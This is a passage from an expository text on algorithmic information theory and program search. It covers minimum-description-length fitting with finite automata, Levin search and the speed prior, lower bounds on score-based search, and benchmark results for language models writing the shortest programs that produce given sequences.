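One of their examples uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and accept or reject it. In a small version, the data are the 256 ten-bit strings that begin with 0 and contain an even number of 1s. The search starts with an automaton that spells out all 256 strings as a branching tree. This automaton needs 769 states and takes about 14,800 bits to describe in the code that Adriaans and Vitányi use. The search then finds a two-state automaton that accepts every string with an even number of 1s. It takes only a few bits to describe, and picking out the 256 observed strings from the 512 ten-bit strings it accepts takes about 510 more, so the total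 falls to about 530 bits.

The code is now 96% shorter, but the model no longer captures that every string begins with 0. Randomness deficiency, the measure of misfit used with the structure function, has risen from almost zero to nearly 500 bits. If the data had been a random half of the 512 strings, the same switch would have saved at least as many bits without worsening the fit. The code lengths therefore don't show whether the fit got worse.

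The trouble comes from the wasteful description of the tree. A program of perhaps 50 bits could describe the same 256 strings by the two properties they share. If the search had used that program, it would never have switched to the two-state automaton. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a switch improves the fit if

bits saved ≥ (length of the old model's program - K(old model)) + a small margin.

The term in brackets is the number of wasted bits in the old description. Here the switch saved about 14,300 bits, but the description of the tree contained about 14,700 wasted bits, so the condition fails. If every model comes with its shortest program, no bits are wasted, and any saving larger than the margin improves the fit. But the condition contains K, so in general nobody can check it.

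Another of their examples, which divides a string into three blocks, does not work as stated. It requires the shortest program for one block to be a third longer than the block, but a program can always just store the block. The example with automata does not have this problem. Adriaans and Vitányi also acknowledge considerable evidence that shortening the code works on some real data.

### Charging for running time

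In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that gives short programs more time than long ones. In phase i, it runs every program of l bits, for l up to i, for 2^(i-l) steps. It stops when a program prints the record. By the Kraft inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so all the phases up to that one take fewer than 2^(i+1). A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes in the first phase for which 2^(i-l) is at least t. Apart from the overhead of switching between programs, the search therefore takes at most

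4 · 2^l · t

steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, it finds a 30-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps within about 72 minutes. For a 60-bit program with the same running time, the limit is about 146,000 years. The 1,000-bit simulator in the running example is hopelessly out of reach.

Levin search in effect ranks programs by l + log2 t, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time, so doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit. Kt(x) is the smallest value of this sum among programs that print x. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because the sum limits how long each program can run.

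The running-time penalty matters little if the true simulator is reasonably fast. A simulator that takes n² steps to print n symbols has a penalty of about 40 bits at a million symbols. But if each symbol takes four times as long as the one before, the penalty grows by two bits per symbol, while a program that simply stores the record grows by about one bit per symbol and runs quickly. The stored copy therefore has the lower total at every length, by a margin that grows with more data, and the search never selects the true simulator, even without noise.

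Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar penalty to the Bayes mixture. *The New AI* bases it on the postulate that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. One can sample from this prior by first tossing a coin until it comes up heads. If that takes i tosses, a machine gets 2^i steps to run a program made of further coin tosses, and this limit halves with every bit the machine reads. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(-l), and it gets the t steps it needs with a probability of roughly 2^(-l)/t. Its weight is therefore about 2^(-2l)/t, so the penalty is about twice the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time.

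*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* shows that, under this prior, only continuations with fast programs remain probable as the record grows. This is an assumption about the world, and an observer whose data come from a short but slow simulator could be persistently wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a guarantee for a slightly different speed prior from *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). If a program can estimate the true process's probabilities in polynomial time, the average difference between this prior's next-step forecasts and the true probabilities tends to zero. In 2016, no comparable result was known for Schmidhuber's own version when the process is random.

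### Short, fast and still hard to find

A simulator can be short and fast and still take exponentially long to find. Levin search, evolutionary methods and many others learn about a candidate program only from its score, which is how much of the record it reproduces. In the single-author preprint *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves a lower limit on the number of candidates such methods must try in the worst case. In one example, a program has k unknown settings that encode a binary number, and every wrong combination scores zero. Searching by score takes (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 550 billion for 40 settings. But anyone who examines the first term of the output can work out all 40 settings with a few calculations for each.

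Silva also proves that, under fairly restrictive conditions, each bit of knowledge built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to test. If the shortest program has 100 bits and the designer builds in 40 bits of knowledge, the search may still have to test about 2^60 candidates. Methods that work from the data instead of the score can avoid this long search, but they miss some programs. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all of a family of sequences that have short, fast programs.

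These are worst cases, and Silva's search program does much better on many sequences. Silva tested it on 3,914 noise-free sequences from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, from cellular automata and from a number puzzle, allowing ten minutes for each. A sequence counted as recovered if it met two conditions. The search had to find a program that printed all the observed terms and was shorter than they were, and a vote among the fitting programs, weighted towards the shortest, had to predict every term held back. The search recovered 2,383 sequences, or 61%. Many of the sequences were duplicates, and it recovered 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29%.

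There were only 17 other cases in which a program compressed the observed terms but the vote failed on the rest. The forecast was right 99% of the time when the search found a program that fitted and compressed the data, although the duplicates make this figure hard to generalise. In 27 cases, the vote was right but the best program was no shorter than the data. One of these sequences records whether the number of divisors of n is odd or even, and its program was 0.45 bits too long. When Silva recorded the number of divisors in more detail, the same number of terms contained more bits, and a 97.7-bit program passed both tests.

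The hardest automaton the search recovered was Rule 30, a row of cells in which each cell updates according to its own state and its neighbours' states. Its centre column looks random. From 375 terms, the search found a 74.5-bit program, and the vote predicted the next 125 correctly. The program updates a row of 512 bits with simple logical operations and reads off one of them, much as the automaton itself works. However, Rule 30 was among the examples Silva had used to develop the search. For most other rules, the centre column isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because the 256 rules of this type produce only 35 different columns. Rule 110's column, for example, consists entirely of 1s.

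### Programs written by language models

A language model can suggest plausible programs without going through all the shorter ones. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* uses a model this way and selects among its suggestions by checking them on independent examples. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested models by giving them a sequence of bytes and asking for the shortest program that produces it. One of their example sequences takes 592 bits to store directly, but 320 bits as a program that joins a few simple lists of numbers.

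The natural data were 128-byte pieces of Wikipedia text, human DNA and speech recordings in three formats. The synthetic sequences came from random programs in a small language for building and combining lists. The table shows how often two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, wrote a correct program in Python. A program failed if it ran for more than five seconds. The table also shows the length of the correct programs relative to the length of the data, both compressed with gzip, a standard compression tool.

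| Data | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, length relative to gzip | Llama, correct | Llama, length relative to gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 3.17 |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 2.06 |
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 1.66 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 1.66 |
| Speech, summary features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 1.58 |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 2.18 |

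On average, even the correct programs were longer than the gzip files. Yoran and colleagues examined samples of the correct programs by hand and found that more than 95% of those for natural data repeated the input in some form, compared with 20% for synthetic data. A high score on natural data thus mostly reflects accurate copying. On 8-bit speech, Llama's accuracy fell from 47% for pieces of 16 bytes to 14% for pieces of 128 bytes, while gzip reduced the longer pieces to 62% of their original size. The longer pieces therefore contained regularities, but the model rarely turned them into a correct program. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

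Yoran and colleagues also trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on a million synthetic sequences paired with the programs that produced them. It wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, and these programs were on average 0.56 times as long as the gzip files. Part of this advantage came from measuring the programs in a code designed for the language that generated the data. On natural data, the model wrote a correct program at most about one time in a thousand.
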